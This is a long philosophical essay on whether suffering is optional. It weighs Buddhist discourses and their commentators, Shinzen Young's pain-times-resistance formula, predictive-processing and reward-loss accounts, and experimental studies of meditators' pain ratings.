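After the comparison with the arrows, the Buddha says that untrained people are *paṭighavā* towards their painful feeling and that an underlying tendency, *paṭighānusaya*, lies behind this. Only some translators use "resist" here. The table compares Bodhi's and Sujato's translations with those of Nyanaponika Thera (Access to Insight's *Sallatha Sutta*) and Thanissaro Bhikkhu (*SN36 6*).

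| Translator | What untrained people do | The tendency behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodhi | harbour "aversion" | "underlying tendency to aversion" |
| Sujato | "resist" | "underlying tendency for repulsion" |
| Nyanaponika | resist "(and resents)" | "underlying tendency of resistance" |
| Thanissaro | are "resistant" | "resistance-obsession" |

"Resist" is a fair translation, but *paṭigha* is a broad word. A note to the Burma Piṭaka Association's translation in Access to Insight's *Maha-satipatthana Sutta* explains it as "anger, disappointment, fear, grief, ill will". The underlying tendency to *paṭigha* is also more than a single act of resisting, since a person can have it when nothing hurts. Becoming free of it would mean losing the disposition to resist, which is much harder than deciding not to resist a particular pain.

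In the discourse, the second arrow is the mental feeling, though people often take it to be resistance. This is especially clear in Thanissaro's translation, where the untrained person has "two pains, physical & mental". The Buddha mentions resistance (*paṭigha*) only afterwards, as something else that untrained people have.

He does not explain how the mental pain and the resistance are related. The commentators thought that arahants and non-returners no longer feel mental pain because they have abandoned *paṭigha*, which suggests that the resistance causes the pain. *The Challenge of Pain* (2018), a study of these discourses, says instead that grief and sorrow trigger the tendency to aversion. Both could be true, since someone who hates her backache may become miserable, and her misery may make her hate it more.

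A defender of the valence view can accept all of this as the causal claim that resistance produces a second painful feeling. The comparison with the arrows is consistent with bodily pain alone being suffering.

At the end of the discourse, the Buddha describes the trained disciple as "detached from suffering", which need not mean that the disciple has no suffering. He also describes the disciple as detached from old age, death and pain, yet trained disciples still grow old and die, and he has just said that they feel pain. A defender of the attitude view therefore can't rely on this description alone to show that the disciple doesn't suffer.

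### From feeling to craving

Buddhists explain the origin of dukkha with a chain of conditions called dependent origination. When the senses meet an object, a feeling (*vedanā*) arises. Feeling leads to craving (*taṇhā*), craving leads to clinging and then a new birth, and birth leads to ageing, death, sorrow and pain.

In his talk *Pain & Suffering* (2002), Thanissaro observes that pain appears at three places in this chain. It is present before sensory contact, mixed with attention and perception, then arises after contact and again at the end, alongside ageing and despair. He distinguishes pain, which comes with having a body, from suffering, which results when craving builds on the pain. He says that arahants feel pain like everyone else. But he thinks the mind has some influence on bodily pain, because people select and magnify sensations before they are aware of doing so. For example,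 a meditator sitting in a cold wind can attend to the warmer parts of her body and feel the warmth spread.

Craving is broader than resistance. Buddhists traditionally distinguish craving for sensual pleasure, craving for existence and craving for non-existence. A note in Access to Insight describes the last as attachment to the idea that there is no life after this one, although of the three it sounds most like wanting a pain to stop. In the discourse on the arrow, the untrained person in pain looks forward to sensual pleasure because he knows of no other escape, much as someone might pour herself a large drink when her back hurts.

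*Taṇhā* is broad enough to include a lonely person's longing for company. The Buddhist account can therefore easily explain why she suffers, even though cravers like her were a difficulty for the attitude view.

Craving also causes suffering over a much longer period than the saying suggests. A commentary in Access to Insight's *The Way of Mindfulness* compares it to a thread that sews beings to suffering. Craving leads to rebirth in another body that will hurt, so it is a cause even of the bodily pain that awakened people still feel. Someone who doesn't believe in rebirth has to give up this part of the account and can keep only the more modest claim that craving and aversion cause mental pain.

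### Three kinds of dukkha

In one short discourse the Buddha lists three kinds of dukkha, and in another his disciple Sāriputta gives the same list to a wanderer who has asked what the word means. Bodhi's notes in Dhamma.gift explain them as follows:

- **Suffering due to pain** (*dukkha-dukkhatā*) is painful feeling, whether bodily or mental. Toothache and grief are examples.
- **Suffering due to change** (*vipariṇāma-dukkhatā*) is pleasant feeling, which brings suffering when it ends.
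- **Suffering due to formations** (*saṅkhāra-dukkhatā*) is everything that depends on conditions, because all such things arise and pass away.

In his translation of the *Dukkhata Sutta* on Access to Insight, Maurice Walshe explains suffering due to pain as "the actual feeling of physical or mental pain or anguish". Neither translator says that the pain must be resisted to count. Sullivan is therefore right that Buddhists class physical pain as dukkha, and a toothache counts as dukkha even when an arahant has it.

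So "dukkha" refers both to something awakened people still have and to what they have supposedly ended. Saying that only mental dukkha ends doesn't resolve the difficulty, because in Bodhi's translation on Dhamma.gift, the Buddha recommends the Noble Eightfold Path for the "utter destruction" of all three kinds on the list, including suffering due to pain.

According to Bodhi, a pleasure is dukkha, in the sense of suffering due to change, because losing it will hurt. This could be true even if the pleasure felt entirely good while it lasted. In lsusr's temperature model, pleasures also count as suffering, but because they are themselves small amounts of it.

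Translators disagree about how to render dukkha. Thanissaro uses "stress" in *Stress*, so suffering due to pain becomes "the stressfulness of pain". "Unsatisfactoriness", another common translation, fits pleasures that end but is an odd word for severe physical pain. The Burma Piṭaka Association leaves the word in Pali when it stands for the first Noble Truth, explaining that "suffering" is inadequate and that dukkha also suggests impermanence, imperfection and insecurity. Francis Story's list of what counts as dukkha, in Access to Insight, includes both parenthood and childlessness.

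### The Buddha's backache

In several discourses, the Buddha's back hurts and he asks a senior disciple to teach in his place so that he can rest. Anālayo (2010), a Buddhist monk and scholar, cites these discourses in *Channa's Suicide in the Saṃyukta-āgama* and concludes that awakening does not end pain or stop a person from trying to relieve it.

Later Buddhists seem to have found this embarrassing. Some commentators said that the Buddha really wanted to use a new assembly hall in all four postures, including lying down. Others said that he wanted to give his disciple a chance to speak. In another text, the Buddha worries that people will accuse him of praising himself if he answers a question about the origins of his clan.

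If the discourses are accurate, the Buddha seems to mind his backache in Brady's sense, because he wants relief and so stops teaching and lies down. Brady would then have to say that the Buddha suffers. An ordinary person who did the same would want the pain to ease, so it looks like special pleading to say that the Buddha was only looking after his back and had no desire about the experience itself. Anyone who believes that the Buddha had pain without suffering needs a narrower idea of resistance, one that lets a person want relief from pain and act on that wish without resisting the pain.

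### Channa

The story of the monk Channa is more difficult. In Sujato's translation of *Majjhima Nikāya 144*, published by Reading Faithfully, Channa is gravely ill and tells Sāriputta that his pain is terrible and growing. His head feels as though a strong man were drilling into it, and his body burns as if two men were holding him over glowing coals. He says he will take his own life. Sāriputta begs him not to and offers to find him food, medicine and a carer, but Channa already has all of these and says he will die "blamelessly".

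Sāriputta questions Channa about doctrine, and Channa answers that he does not regard his senses or his mind as himself. Another monk, Mahācunda, reminds him of a teaching that someone who depends on nothing is not agitated. Soon after the two monks leave, Channa takes his life. Sāriputta asks the Buddha where Channa has been reborn. The Buddha reminds him of what Channa said about being blameless. He says that he blames a person who lays down one body and takes up another, and that Channa has not done this.

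Since only an awakened person escapes rebirth, Channa must have been awakened by the time he died. Nawa (2011), in *チャンナの自殺* ("Channa's Suicide"), notes that neither the commentators nor modern scholars dispute this. They disagree about whether he was already awakened when he told Sāriputta about his pain.

The commentators said that Channa was an ordinary man until his last moments, when fear of death led him to insight and he became an arahant just as he died. Damien Keown, in *Buddhism and Suicide* (1996), points out that the discourse contains none of these details. He suggests that the commentators could not accept that an arahant would kill himself or be unable to tolerate pain. They may also have wanted to distance themselves from the Jains, some of whom fasted to death.

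Keown does agree with the commentators that *anupavajja*, the word Sujato translates as "blameless", means "not reborn" here. Keown thinks this meaning suits the conversation better, since Sāriputta had asked about Channa's rebirth, not about the morality of his act. If so, the Buddha was not approving of suicide. Keown thinks Sāriputta's plea to Channa to go on living shows the normal Buddhist attitude.

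Anālayo argues that Channa was already an arahant. If Channa had been wrong about his own attainment, Sāriputta would have been right to doubt him, and it would be odd for the Buddha to answer those doubts by repeating Channa's claim. Channa also says that he has served his teacher well, and elsewhere in the canon similar words are part of a declaration of full awakening. A Chinese translation of a parallel version also suggests that he was an arahant. In it the Buddha says that Channa committed "no serious fault", which is weaker than calling him blameless but counts against reading the key word as "not reborn". Anālayo admits that the story is ambivalent, because Channa's visitors evidently doubted how detached he was.

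Anālayo's reading is more convincing because it explains the Buddha's answer without adding events that nobody could have witnessed. According to Nawa, most modern studies also take Channa to have been awakened already. On this reading, Channa was in such pain that he did not want to live, even though he had no aversion left by the commentators' own theory of arahants. Most English speakers would say that he was suffering. Brady would presumably agree, since Channa's wish to be free of the pain moved him to act.

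Someone who thinks that arahants do not suffer could reply that Channa was describing how severe his pain was, not how distressed he felt. There is some support for this in Anālayo's observation that the Buddha uses the same comparisons, the drill and the glowing coals, for the pain he felt while holding his breath as an ascetic before his awakening, and says that it "did not invade my mind". So the comparisons don't prove that Channa was distressed. But in the Chinese version, Channa says that the pain is difficult to bear and gives this as his reason for wanting to die. If this was pain without suffering, then someone can be free of suffering and still find life unbearable, which is much less than people expect when they hear that suffering is optional.

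If the commentators were right, Channa's case doesn't contradict the saying, because he still had aversion when he complained. But they inferred that he was unawakened partly from his failure to bear the pain, which assumes that awakened people can bear any pain. Their view therefore can't be used as evidence for that claim.

### The promise to end pain and distress

The *Satipaṭṭhāna Sutta*, the discourse on establishing mindfulness, opens with a promise that seems to contradict the saying. In the Burma Piṭaka Association's translation, the Buddha recommends mindfulness for "the complete destruction of pain and distress". The Pali phrase, which Reading Faithfully's *Dīgha Nikāya 22* prints beside Sujato's translation, is *dukkhadomanassānaṁ atthaṅgamāya*. It has two words for what will end, *dukkha* and *domanassa*, rather than the broad word *dukkha* alone.

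*Domanassa* means mental pain, so the *dukkha* next to it most likely means bodily pain. The commentary in *The Way of Mindfulness* confirms this by explaining the phrase as the ending of "bodily suffering and mental grief". Its Pali adjectives for bodily and mental, *kāyika* and *cetasika*, are the ones the Buddha uses to distinguish the two feelings in the discourse on the arrow. Sujato's "pain and sadness" and Bodhi's "pain and grief", in Pali Study Group's *Majjhima Nikāya · M10*, keep the contrast. The Buddha is therefore promising an end to both arrows, the bodily pain as well as the mental.

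The commentators illustrated the end of bodily suffering with stories. When robbers came to kill a monk named Tissa, he asked to live one more night and broke his own legs to guarantee that he would not escape. He suppressed his pain, meditated until dawn and became an arahant. Another monk suppressed his pain and became an arahant through meditation while a tiger was eating him. The stories show that the commentators thought meditation could overcome extreme pain, but they don't make clear whether Tissa's legs stopped hurting or hurt as much as before without disturbing him. Either way, this would not be a lasting end to bodily pain in someone who went on living.

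In their notes at BuddhaNet, the translators give a more general explanation. They prefer "cessation" to "destruction" because meditators don't attack their pain. They say physical and mental pain both cease for lack of craving, as a fire goes out for lack of fuel. This would conflict with the Buddha's backache and the discourse on the arrow if it meant that bodily pain stops as soon as craving does.

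The simplest way to reconcile the discourses is to suppose that mental pain ends at awakening and bodily pain ends when the awakened person dies, because without craving there is no further birth and so no further body to hurt. Mahācunda's advice to Channa fits this well, since it identifies the end of suffering with the end of dying and being reborn. On this reading, the Buddha taught that bodily pain is inevitable for anyone who has a body, but that a person can eventually stop being reborn in one.

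## What it means to resist a sensation

Most people who recommend acceptance today claim that someone in pain can suffer less in this life by resisting the pain less, not that acceptance will end rebirth. The best-known version is the formula "suffering = pain × resistance," from Shinzen Young, an American meditation teacher who trained in several Buddhist traditions. The email newsletter DailyGood quoted it in May 2002, and meditators still quote it.

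### Young's formula

*Suffering = Pain × Resistance*, an essay by a meditator who uses Young's techniques, collects Young's definitions. Pain is "any uncomfortable sensation". Resistance is "any push and pull, any craving and aversion" that interferes with the pain. Suffering is "a kind of internal civil war", a pressure that develops when one part of a person conflicts with another.

An uncomfortable sensation already feels bad, so the formula seems to make the stronger of the two claims in "pain is inevitable, suffering is optional". In *Natural Pain Relief*, Young (2016) describes pain without resistance: "Does it hurt? Yes. Is that a problem? No." But some of his other descriptions fit the weaker claim better. He says pain can soften when observed and even break up into something like champagne bubbles, which doesn't sound very unpleasant. He also says meeting pain skilfully brings a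 good feeling that can eventually eclipse the suffering. A defender of the valence view would say such a meditator isn't suffering because she no longer feels bad overall.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a man has a backache of strength 8 and resists it with strength 5. The last column uses a variant by Brumet, one of Young's students, whose *Dharma Math I* multiplies pain by resistance squared.

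| Situation | Pain | Resistance | Suffering (Young) | Suffering (Brumet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backache | 8 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| A painkiller halves the pain | 4 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| He halves his resistance | 8 | 2.5 | 20 | 50 |
| He stops resisting | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pain goes away | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Under Young's formula, halving the man's pain reduces his suffering as much as halving his resistance does. Under Brumet's, halving his pain halves his suffering, but halving his resistance cuts it to a quarter. Brumet concludes that reducing resistance relieves suffering more effectively than reducing pain does.

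The last row is a problem for both, because people who crave a drug or long for company may suffer without any bodily pain. The pseudonymous blogger jbkjr defends the saying but rejects the formula for this reason, and holds that craving a pleasure is enough for suffering.

Young replies that a pain too faint to notice can cause immense suffering if a person resists it strongly enough, and that this is often behind substance abuse. A pain of 0.1 multiplied by a resistance of 400 also gives 40. This preserves the formula, but only by assuming a pain that the addict doesn't feel.

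According to *Suffering = Pain × Resistance*, Young has a companion formula for pleasure: frustration = pleasure × grasping. It fits a man who can't enjoy his holiday because he keeps thinking about how soon it will end. But the lonely person has no pleasure to grasp at, so the formula fits her only if "pleasure" includes the pleasure she is missing.

### What the formula can mean without units

Nobody has a unit for pain or resistance. We can say that one length is half another because lengths have a unit and a true zero. If a patient rates her resistance at 5 today and 2.5 next week, we learn that it has gone down, but not that it has halved. Brumet presents his equation as a teaching aid and knows of no objective measure for any of its terms. Young calls his equations "linear approximations".

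If the numbers only rank cases, there is no fact about whether Young or Brumet is right. Relabeling resistances of 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 4 and 9 would preserve their order but turn Brumet's formula into Young's.

Even without units, the formula implies that more pain or more resistance means more suffering as long as the other is present, and that nobody suffers if either is absent. The second implication is why the formula multiplies the two instead of adding them. If suffering were pain plus resistance, a person who stopped resisting would still suffer from the pain itself, which is roughly what a defender of the valence view thinks.

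Ordinary people's pain ratings couldn't test whether suffering is pain multiplied by resistance if Young is right about what they are rating. He thinks unconscious resistance has usually turned pain into suffering before we notice it, so what we call pain is already a mixture of pain and resistance. A man who rates his backache at 8 would then be reporting something closer to suffering than to pain alone.

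The formula also leaves open whether resistance causes suffering or is part of it. Young says that resistance produces a pressure called suffering, which sounds like a causal claim. But he also describes suffering as a civil war. A war consists of fighting, so the comparison suggests that resistance is part of suffering rather than its cause.

### Six things people call resistance

Imagine a dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has fully worked. The patient might resist in at least six ways, and a different test shows whether each is absent.

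| Sense of "resist" | What the patient does | Sign that it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bracing the body | She grips the armrests and holds her breath | Her hands and breathing are relaxed |
| Turning attention away | She counts the ceiling tiles | She can describe where the pain is and how it changes |
| Preferring that it stop | She would rather not feel this | Offered a free and harmless way to end the sensation, she doesn't care whether she gets it |
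| Acting to stop it | She raises a hand to make the dentist pause | She could end it and does nothing |
| Being unable to accept it | She feels that she can't be all right while this goes on | Told that it will last another minute, she lets it |
| Judging that it should not be happening | She thinks the dentist ought to have waited | Asked whether anything has gone wrong, she sincerely says no |

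These often occur together, but they don't have to. The patient could raise her hand calmly. She could think the dentist careless without being upset, or blame nobody and still find the pain intolerable. Similarly, Kauppinen's criminal hates her hard labour but thinks she deserves it. Bracing can be a reflex. The writer Kaj Sotala once stepped under a freezing shower during an unusual state that followed meditation. Sotala gasped and sank to the floor with a racing heart, but was unsure afterwards whether the shower had felt uncomfortable at any point.

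Turning attention away from pain doesn't fit the formula well. If it counted as resistance, distraction should make people suffer more, but a good film often brings relief from a toothache. Young recommends the opposite, telling meditators to study a pain's size, shape and borders, and to watch it as they might watch a lizard on a wall. This may help too, but the benefit can't come from attention alone, since a person can pay close attention to her pain and still hate it.

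Young's examples of resistance come from several rows of the table. A person with a painful leg may tighten her jaw, or think "I can't stand this pain" or "When is it going to stop?" He doesn't count fighting the illness that causes the pain as resistance, and he thinks people who stop fighting the sensation have more energy left for recovery. He doesn't object to painkillers. But people usually take an aspirin because they wish the sensation would stop, and Young counts wishes as resistance. He therefore needs to distinguish wishes that make people suffer from wishes that only lead them to take a painkiller.

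### Aversion and mere preference

jbkjr draws this distinction. Aversion, in the sense that is supposed to cause suffering, "finds the way things presently are fundamentally unacceptable". The averse person feels that she is not okay as long as the pain is there. Someone with only a preference would like the pain to stop but will be okay either way. If you stabbed a person who had no aversion left, jbkjr says, they would still go to hospital and have the wound treated.

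Finding a sensation unacceptable, the fifth sense in the table, is the narrower idea of resistance that the story of the Buddha's backache seemed to require. The Buddha can prefer relief and lie down to get it without finding the pain unacceptable. This sense also fits well with desire theories of unpleasantness, because the remaining preference for relief could keep a sensation unpleasant after the aversion had gone.

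People who hold an attitude view disagree about ordinary cases. On Brady's definition, a stabbed person is suffering if they go to hospital because they want to be rid of the pain, and so is nearly everyone who takes a painkiller because something hurts. On jbkjr's definition, these people are suffering only if they can't be at peace with the pain.

Some readers doubt that there are two kinds of wanting. One reader of jbkjr's post found it hard to imagine a strong desire for pizza with only a weak craving for it. jbkjr replied with examples such as preferring one wording of a sentence or choosing a song. But these preferences are weak, so they leave open the possibility that aversion is just a very strong preference. A better example would be a surgeon who cares enormously whether a patient lives, yet stays calm when the odds turn bad. The surgeon's preference is as strong as anyone's, but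 the surgeon doesn't refuse to accept the situation. So the distinction is real. It is less clear that anyone can stay this calm during their own severe pain, which is much harder to stand back from than a patient on an operating table.

"Experiential avoidance" is a related idea from acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of behaviour therapy that Steven Hayes and colleagues developed. It occurs when a person is unwilling to stay in contact with a private experience, such as a bodily sensation, an emotion, a thought or a memory, and takes steps to change the experience, have it less often, or avoid the situations that bring it on. An example is a man who stops seeing his friends because sitting in a restaurant hurts his back.

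Experiential avoidance combines being unable to accept an experience, turning away from it, and acting to stop it. Therapists worry about it mainly because of what people lose through it, in this case the man's friendships. Going to the restaurant and letting his back hurt would be one sign of improvement. But he might still dislike the pain intensely there, so he could overcome his avoidance and continue to suffer by almost any definition.

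### Sotala's account of craving

None of this explains why refusing to accept a pain should feel bad. Sotala proposes a mechanism based on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce the errors. Ribbonfarm's *Predictable Identities 27* (2020), which summarises Sotala's idea, illustrates the two ways to remove an error with the example of wanting pizza. Your brain predicts the taste of pizza, but there is no pizza in your mouth. You can make the prediction true by getting a slice, or you can give up the prediction.

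Applied to a sore leg, the account goes like this:

1. Signals from the leg support the conclusion "I am in pain".
2. Craving, which for Sotala includes aversion, produces a competing prediction: "I am not in pain".
3. The brain looks for a way to satisfy both. If taking weight off the leg ends the pain, the prediction comes true and the conflict is over.
4. If nothing ends the pain, the brain would normally drop the prediction that doesn't fit the evidence. Craving keeps it in place.
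5. The continuing conflict produces a further signal, which people feel as unsatisfactoriness. The stronger the conflict, the worse it feels.

Thinking about painkillers doesn't help by itself, because the imagined relief matches the craving but not the signals from the leg. But it can get someone to walk to the medicine cabinet.

The account explains why people keep resisting even when resisting does no good. Concentrating on a wish makes it seem a little more likely to come true, and letting it go can feel like making the bad outcome real. Sotala thinks this happens in grief, when people keep going over what they could have done to save a friend who is already dead.

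The last step is weak because an unresolved conflict between predictions and evidence doesn't have to be unpleasant. Sotala's model for the conflict is binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye sees a different picture, such as a face and a house. People see the two alternately because the brain can't find one scene that fits both, yet they don't find this especially uncomfortable. Sotala acknowledges this and therefore supposes that conflicts involving craving also set off a signal that teaches people to avoid them. Such a signal would be useful to an animal, but it is an extra assumption, and Sotala's explanation of suffering depends on it.

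A defender of the valence view could accept all five steps as an account of how craving adds a second bad feeling to the pain, and still hold that the pain was already suffering.

Sotala thinks craving has uses. Suppose the best plan you have found gives you a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Someone without craving may calmly carry it out, while someone who finds those odds unacceptable may keep looking and discover a better one. Losing craving can also be risky. Expert meditators have sometimes ignored severe pain for which they should have seen a doctor.

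### Hyvärinen's account of frustration

In *Summary of "Painful Intelligence"* (2024), Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, approaches suffering through the theory of artificial agents. He starts with an agent that chooses a goal, plans how to reach it and acts. When the plan fails, the agent is frustrated. He then generalises this to agents that learn from rewards instead of pursuing a single goal. Such an agent is frustrated when it gets less reward than it expected, and he calls the difference reward loss. Agents need errors like this to learn. Success also raises an agent's expectations, so the agent is never satisfied for long.

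Hyvärinen treats a threat as the prospect of a large and sufficiently probable frustration, which lets him include Cassell's idea that people suffer when something threatens them as persons. An advanced robot could also be said to suffer by these definitions, although he thinks computers are most likely not conscious and so can't experience suffering as people do.

In *Overview of the causes and mechanisms*, a chapter of the book, he puts the theory into an equation:

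frustration = perceived reward loss × certainty × attention × (number of times the person relives it + 1)

Suppose a woman expects a course of physiotherapy to reduce her pain by six points, but it falls by only two, a loss of 4. She is certain of the loss (1), gives it half her attention (0.5), and goes over it three more times on the way home, for a total of four. Her frustration is 4 × 1 × 0.5 × 4 = 8. If she had not gone over it, the result would have been 2. If she had expected only two points of improvement, her loss and frustration would both have been zero. As in Young's formula, the result is zero if any factor is zero. Hyvärinen uses the equation to show which factors frustration depends on, and doesn't claim that anyone could measure suffering this way.

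The equation has no term for resistance. The closest term is desire, which leads the person to set goals that can fail. This easily explains why the lonely person suffers, since she wants company and doesn't get it. Hyvärinen's attention factor refers to attention to the loss, so it doesn't conflict with Young's advice to look closely at pain. A meditator can attend to the burning in her knee without attending to the difference between it and what she had hoped for.

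Bodily pain is harder for the theory to explain. Someone who has had the same backache for ten years expects to have it tomorrow. When it arrives, she gets what she expected, so there is no reward loss, but she may still suffer a great deal. Hyvärinen regards not getting what one wants and not getting what one expects as closely related, perhaps the same, but a person with chronic pain can get what she expects without getting what she wants. He could reply that people form many expectations unconsciously and over very short times, so part of her brain goes on expecting comfort whatever she believes. That may be true, but it would be difficult to check.

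jbkjr disagrees with Hyvärinen about frustration. On jbkjr's view, a person who craves something suffers from the craving even if she gets it, and a person with an unsatisfied preference doesn't suffer unless she is attached to having it satisfied. Two accounts that both owe much to Buddhism therefore give different answers about someone who calmly fails to get what she wants. Hyvärinen could try to explain her calm by saying that she pays little attention to the loss or doesn't take it seriously.

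### The risk of an empty thesis

Suppose a woman with a migraine is lying in a dark room. Her muscles are loose, she isn't telling herself anything about the pain, and she feels terrible. A defender of Young's formula can say that she must be resisting unconsciously. If an addict suffers without noticeable pain, the defender can say that there must be a pain too faint to notice. If defenders are free to add whichever factor seems to be missing, no case can count against the formula. And if "resistance" just means whatever turns an experience into suffering, the claim that suffering requires resistance is true only by definition.

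jbkjr defines suffering as the unsatisfactoriness that arises from craving, aversion and clinging. Given this definition, nobody needs to meditate to find out that craving causes suffering.

A definition that mentions a cause can still be useful. Sunburn is by definition a burn from the sun, but you can discover that the red patch on your shoulder is sunburn and not a rash. Similarly, people could discover that what they ordinarily call suffering always comes from aversion, and jbkjr asks readers to look for this in their own experience. To do that, they need a way to recognise aversion other than by noticing that they are suffering.

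The tests in the table of six senses begin to give the thesis content, but in several of those senses it also starts to look false. The woman with the migraine isn't bracing, turning away or doing anything to end the pain. She surely prefers that it stop, but so does jbkjr's stabbed person, who is supposed not to suffer. Sotala and Hyvärinen offer an alternative, because a scientist might one day detect a prediction that conflicts with the senses, or a reward that falls short, without asking anyone about suffering. Neither writer provides a method for doing this with a patient in pain.

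The remaining sense of resistance, being unable to accept the pain, is the most promising. If the woman feels that she can't be all right until the migraine ends, she is suffering by almost anyone's standards. This part of the thesis is hard to dispute but not very informative, since feeling that way sounds more like a description of suffering than a cause of it. The thesis also says that a person with an equally bad migraine who can accept it isn't suffering at all. That claim is substantive, because a defender of the valence view would deny it.

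### Whether anyone can choose not to resist

"Optional" suggests a choice, but much resistance doesn't seem to be chosen. Young says that we have no control over unconscious resistance, and that resistance often grows when a pain lasts. He writes that "it is never necessary to suffer", but when he explains the formula he adds "at least in theory". In practice, he thinks people can gradually unlearn the habit through careful observation, and he warns that meditation is usually not a quick fix.

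Hyvärinen argues in *Retraining neural networks by meditation*, a chapter from the first edition of his book, that the change is slow because a conscious decision to think differently often has little effect on the unconscious processes that produce expectations and disappointments. Those processes learn from many repetitions, as artificial neural networks do. Repeating to yourself that everything is impermanent teaches them very little, because they don't work with words. He thinks meditation works better because the meditator watches things change and sees her attempts at control fail, but it still takes a lot of practice.

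The natural reply is that suffering is optional in the sense that you can learn to avoid it over time, as you can learn a language, even if you can't simply decide to stop. This is a reasonable use of the word, and it makes the saying decent advice for someone with the time and energy to train. But it doesn't help a person who has never meditated and is having her first kidney stone. A reader of jbkjr's post compared suffering to poverty, which some people can also escape with a great deal of work, and pointed out that this isn't much help to someone who is asking you for money.

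Some sufferers can't take up the option. jbkjr doesn't expect chickens to meditate, and concludes that the best way to reduce their suffering is to give them less painful lives. The same presumably applies to babies and people with advanced dementia. The saying is true at most of adults who can do the training.

Resistance is hard to give up because people usually try to stop resisting in order to feel better. A man who relaxes into his backache but keeps checking whether it has eased still wants to be rid of it, and he may become annoyed with himself for failing to accept it. Young tells meditators to aim only at observing pain and opening to it as it is, not at softening it. Brumet gives similar advice about resistance, which he thinks will fade if people notice it without "resisting the resistance". This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the pain is the only reason for trying.

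## Evidence from meditators

Some meditators have spent tens of thousands of hours learning not to resist what they feel. Researchers have put hot probes on their skin, given them electric shocks and asked them to rate the pain. Whether the ratings favour the valence view or the attitude view depends on what each view predicts.

### What should happen when resistance falls

Suppose a volunteer has a hot probe on her leg and gives the pain 7 out of 10 for intensity, 7 for unpleasantness and 7 for suffering. She then stops resisting and rates the same heat again. She might give any of these sets of ratings:

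| Intensity | Unpleasantness | Suffering | Which view can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | Both |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | The attitude view |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | The valence view |

If a volunteer's pain becomes less unpleasant and she also suffers less, a defender of the valence view can say that resisting the pain had made it feel worse. A defender of the attitude view can say that she suffers less because she resists less, and that the pain also became less unpleasant. Desire theories of unpleasantness predict this result if she gave up her desire for the sensation to stop.

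The two views make different predictions only if the meditator's pain stays just as unpleasant. In that case, Brady's theory implies that her suffering should disappear if she has really stopped minding the pain, while the valence view implies that it should stay the same.

The attitude view requires that people can feel something unpleasant without resisting it, and psychologists have described such a state. *Reliability and validity of an equanimity questionnaire* summarises the "decoupling model" of Hadash and colleagues, who define equanimity as the separation of desire from the hedonic tone of an experience (roughly, how pleasant or unpleasant it is). Normally an unpleasant feeling brings a wish to be rid of it. In a person with equanimity, the feeling would still be unpleasant but the wish would be weaker or absent. If Heathwood is right, nobody can separate the two completely, because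 the unpleasantness consists in the wish. The model defines equanimity but doesn't show that anyone has it.

*Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction* suggests how such a separation might happen. On this account, the brain of someone in deep meditation stops selecting the high-level plans it normally uses to pursue its preferences, so the person reacts less to whatever happens. This requires surroundings safe enough that she doesn't need those plans. The account would explain why she does nothing about a pain, but it doesn't establish whether the pain still feels bad to her.

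### Long-term meditators

*Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (Perlman et al., 2010) compared two kinds of meditation during painful heat. In focused attention, people concentrated on a cross rather than the heat. In open monitoring, they observed whatever they felt without judging or reacting to it. During open monitoring, long-term meditators reported a larger drop than novices in unpleasantness, but not in intensity. Focused attention had no significant effect. Open monitoring is much closer to what people mean by acceptance, so the result suggests that the meditators were not just distracting themselves.

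Antoine Lutz and colleagues found the same pattern in 2013. According to *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, they applied heat of up to 49 °C to the wrists of 14 long-term meditators and 14 novices. The groups rated the intensity about the same, but the meditators found the heat less unpleasant. Before the heat arrived, the meditators had less activity than the novices in brain regions linked to anxiety. During the heat, they had more activity in a network that responds to important events, so they were probably not blocking out the pain.

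In ServiceSpace's talk *Neuroscience Of Pain Vs Suffering*, a scientist describes being one of the long-term meditators in a study by Lutz and Richard Davidson. A sound warned the volunteers that heat would come in ten seconds. While waiting, the scientist noticed the reactions the sound caused instead of rehearsing the pain. The talk presents the meditators' lower unpleasantness ratings as "the neural signature of the difference between suffering and pain" and concludes that suffering equals pain times resistance.

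The ratings don't support that conclusion. By this account, the researchers asked about intensity and unpleasantness, not about suffering or resistance. Treating lower unpleasantness as less suffering assumes the valence view, that suffering is a matter of how unpleasant an experience is. Lower ratings also can't show that suffering would disappear if resistance did.

Lutz says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Meditation expertise changes experience of pain* that the aim is to change "your relationship to the pain, rather than changing the experience itself". But unpleasantness is part of the experience, and it was lower in the meditators.

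*Mindfulness meditation is related to sensory-affective uncoupling of pain* (Zorn and colleagues, 2020) compared how novice and expert meditators responded to painful heat. The researchers made the heat harder to accept by not telling participants whether it would last 8 or 16 seconds. The novices had two days of training and about 20 hours of practice. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, a 2025 review, reports that there were 27 experts with an average of 41,357 hours of experience, equivalent to eight hours a day for about fourteen years. In both groups, open monitoring reduced the pain's unpleasantness but not its intensity, compared with distraction. The longer heat raised the experts' unpleasantness ratings less than the novices'.

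People who tended to catastrophize, by magnifying pain and feeling helpless about it, had a smaller gap between their ratings of intensity and unpleasantness during the longer heat. This fits the causal claim that some reactions to pain make it feel worse. It doesn't test the constitutive claim, because these ratings didn't measure suffering.

Zen meditators also seem to differ in the sensation itself. In a 2011 study by Joshua Grant and colleagues, 13 Zen meditators and 13 other people received heat on the calf, at a temperature chosen for each person to produce an intensity rating of 6 or 7 out of 10. *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception* gives the average temperatures as 49.9 °C for the meditators and 47.9 °C for the others. Summarising related work in Mind & Life Institute's *The neurobiology of mindfulness meditation for the control of pain*, Grant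 reports that meditators' intensity ratings fell further while they practised mindfulness, and that those with more hours of training got more relief.

In the 2011 study, the Zen meditators also showed weaker links between brain regions that process signals of harm and regions that appraise them. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* reports that meditators with weaker links tolerated more pain. Grant and colleagues think Zen meditators still attend to the sensation but appraise it less. This sounds like the accepting meditator, except that the Zen meditators felt a milder sensation at any given temperature. A less intense pain is likely to be less unpleasant too, whatever the person's attitude.

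### Beginners and placebos

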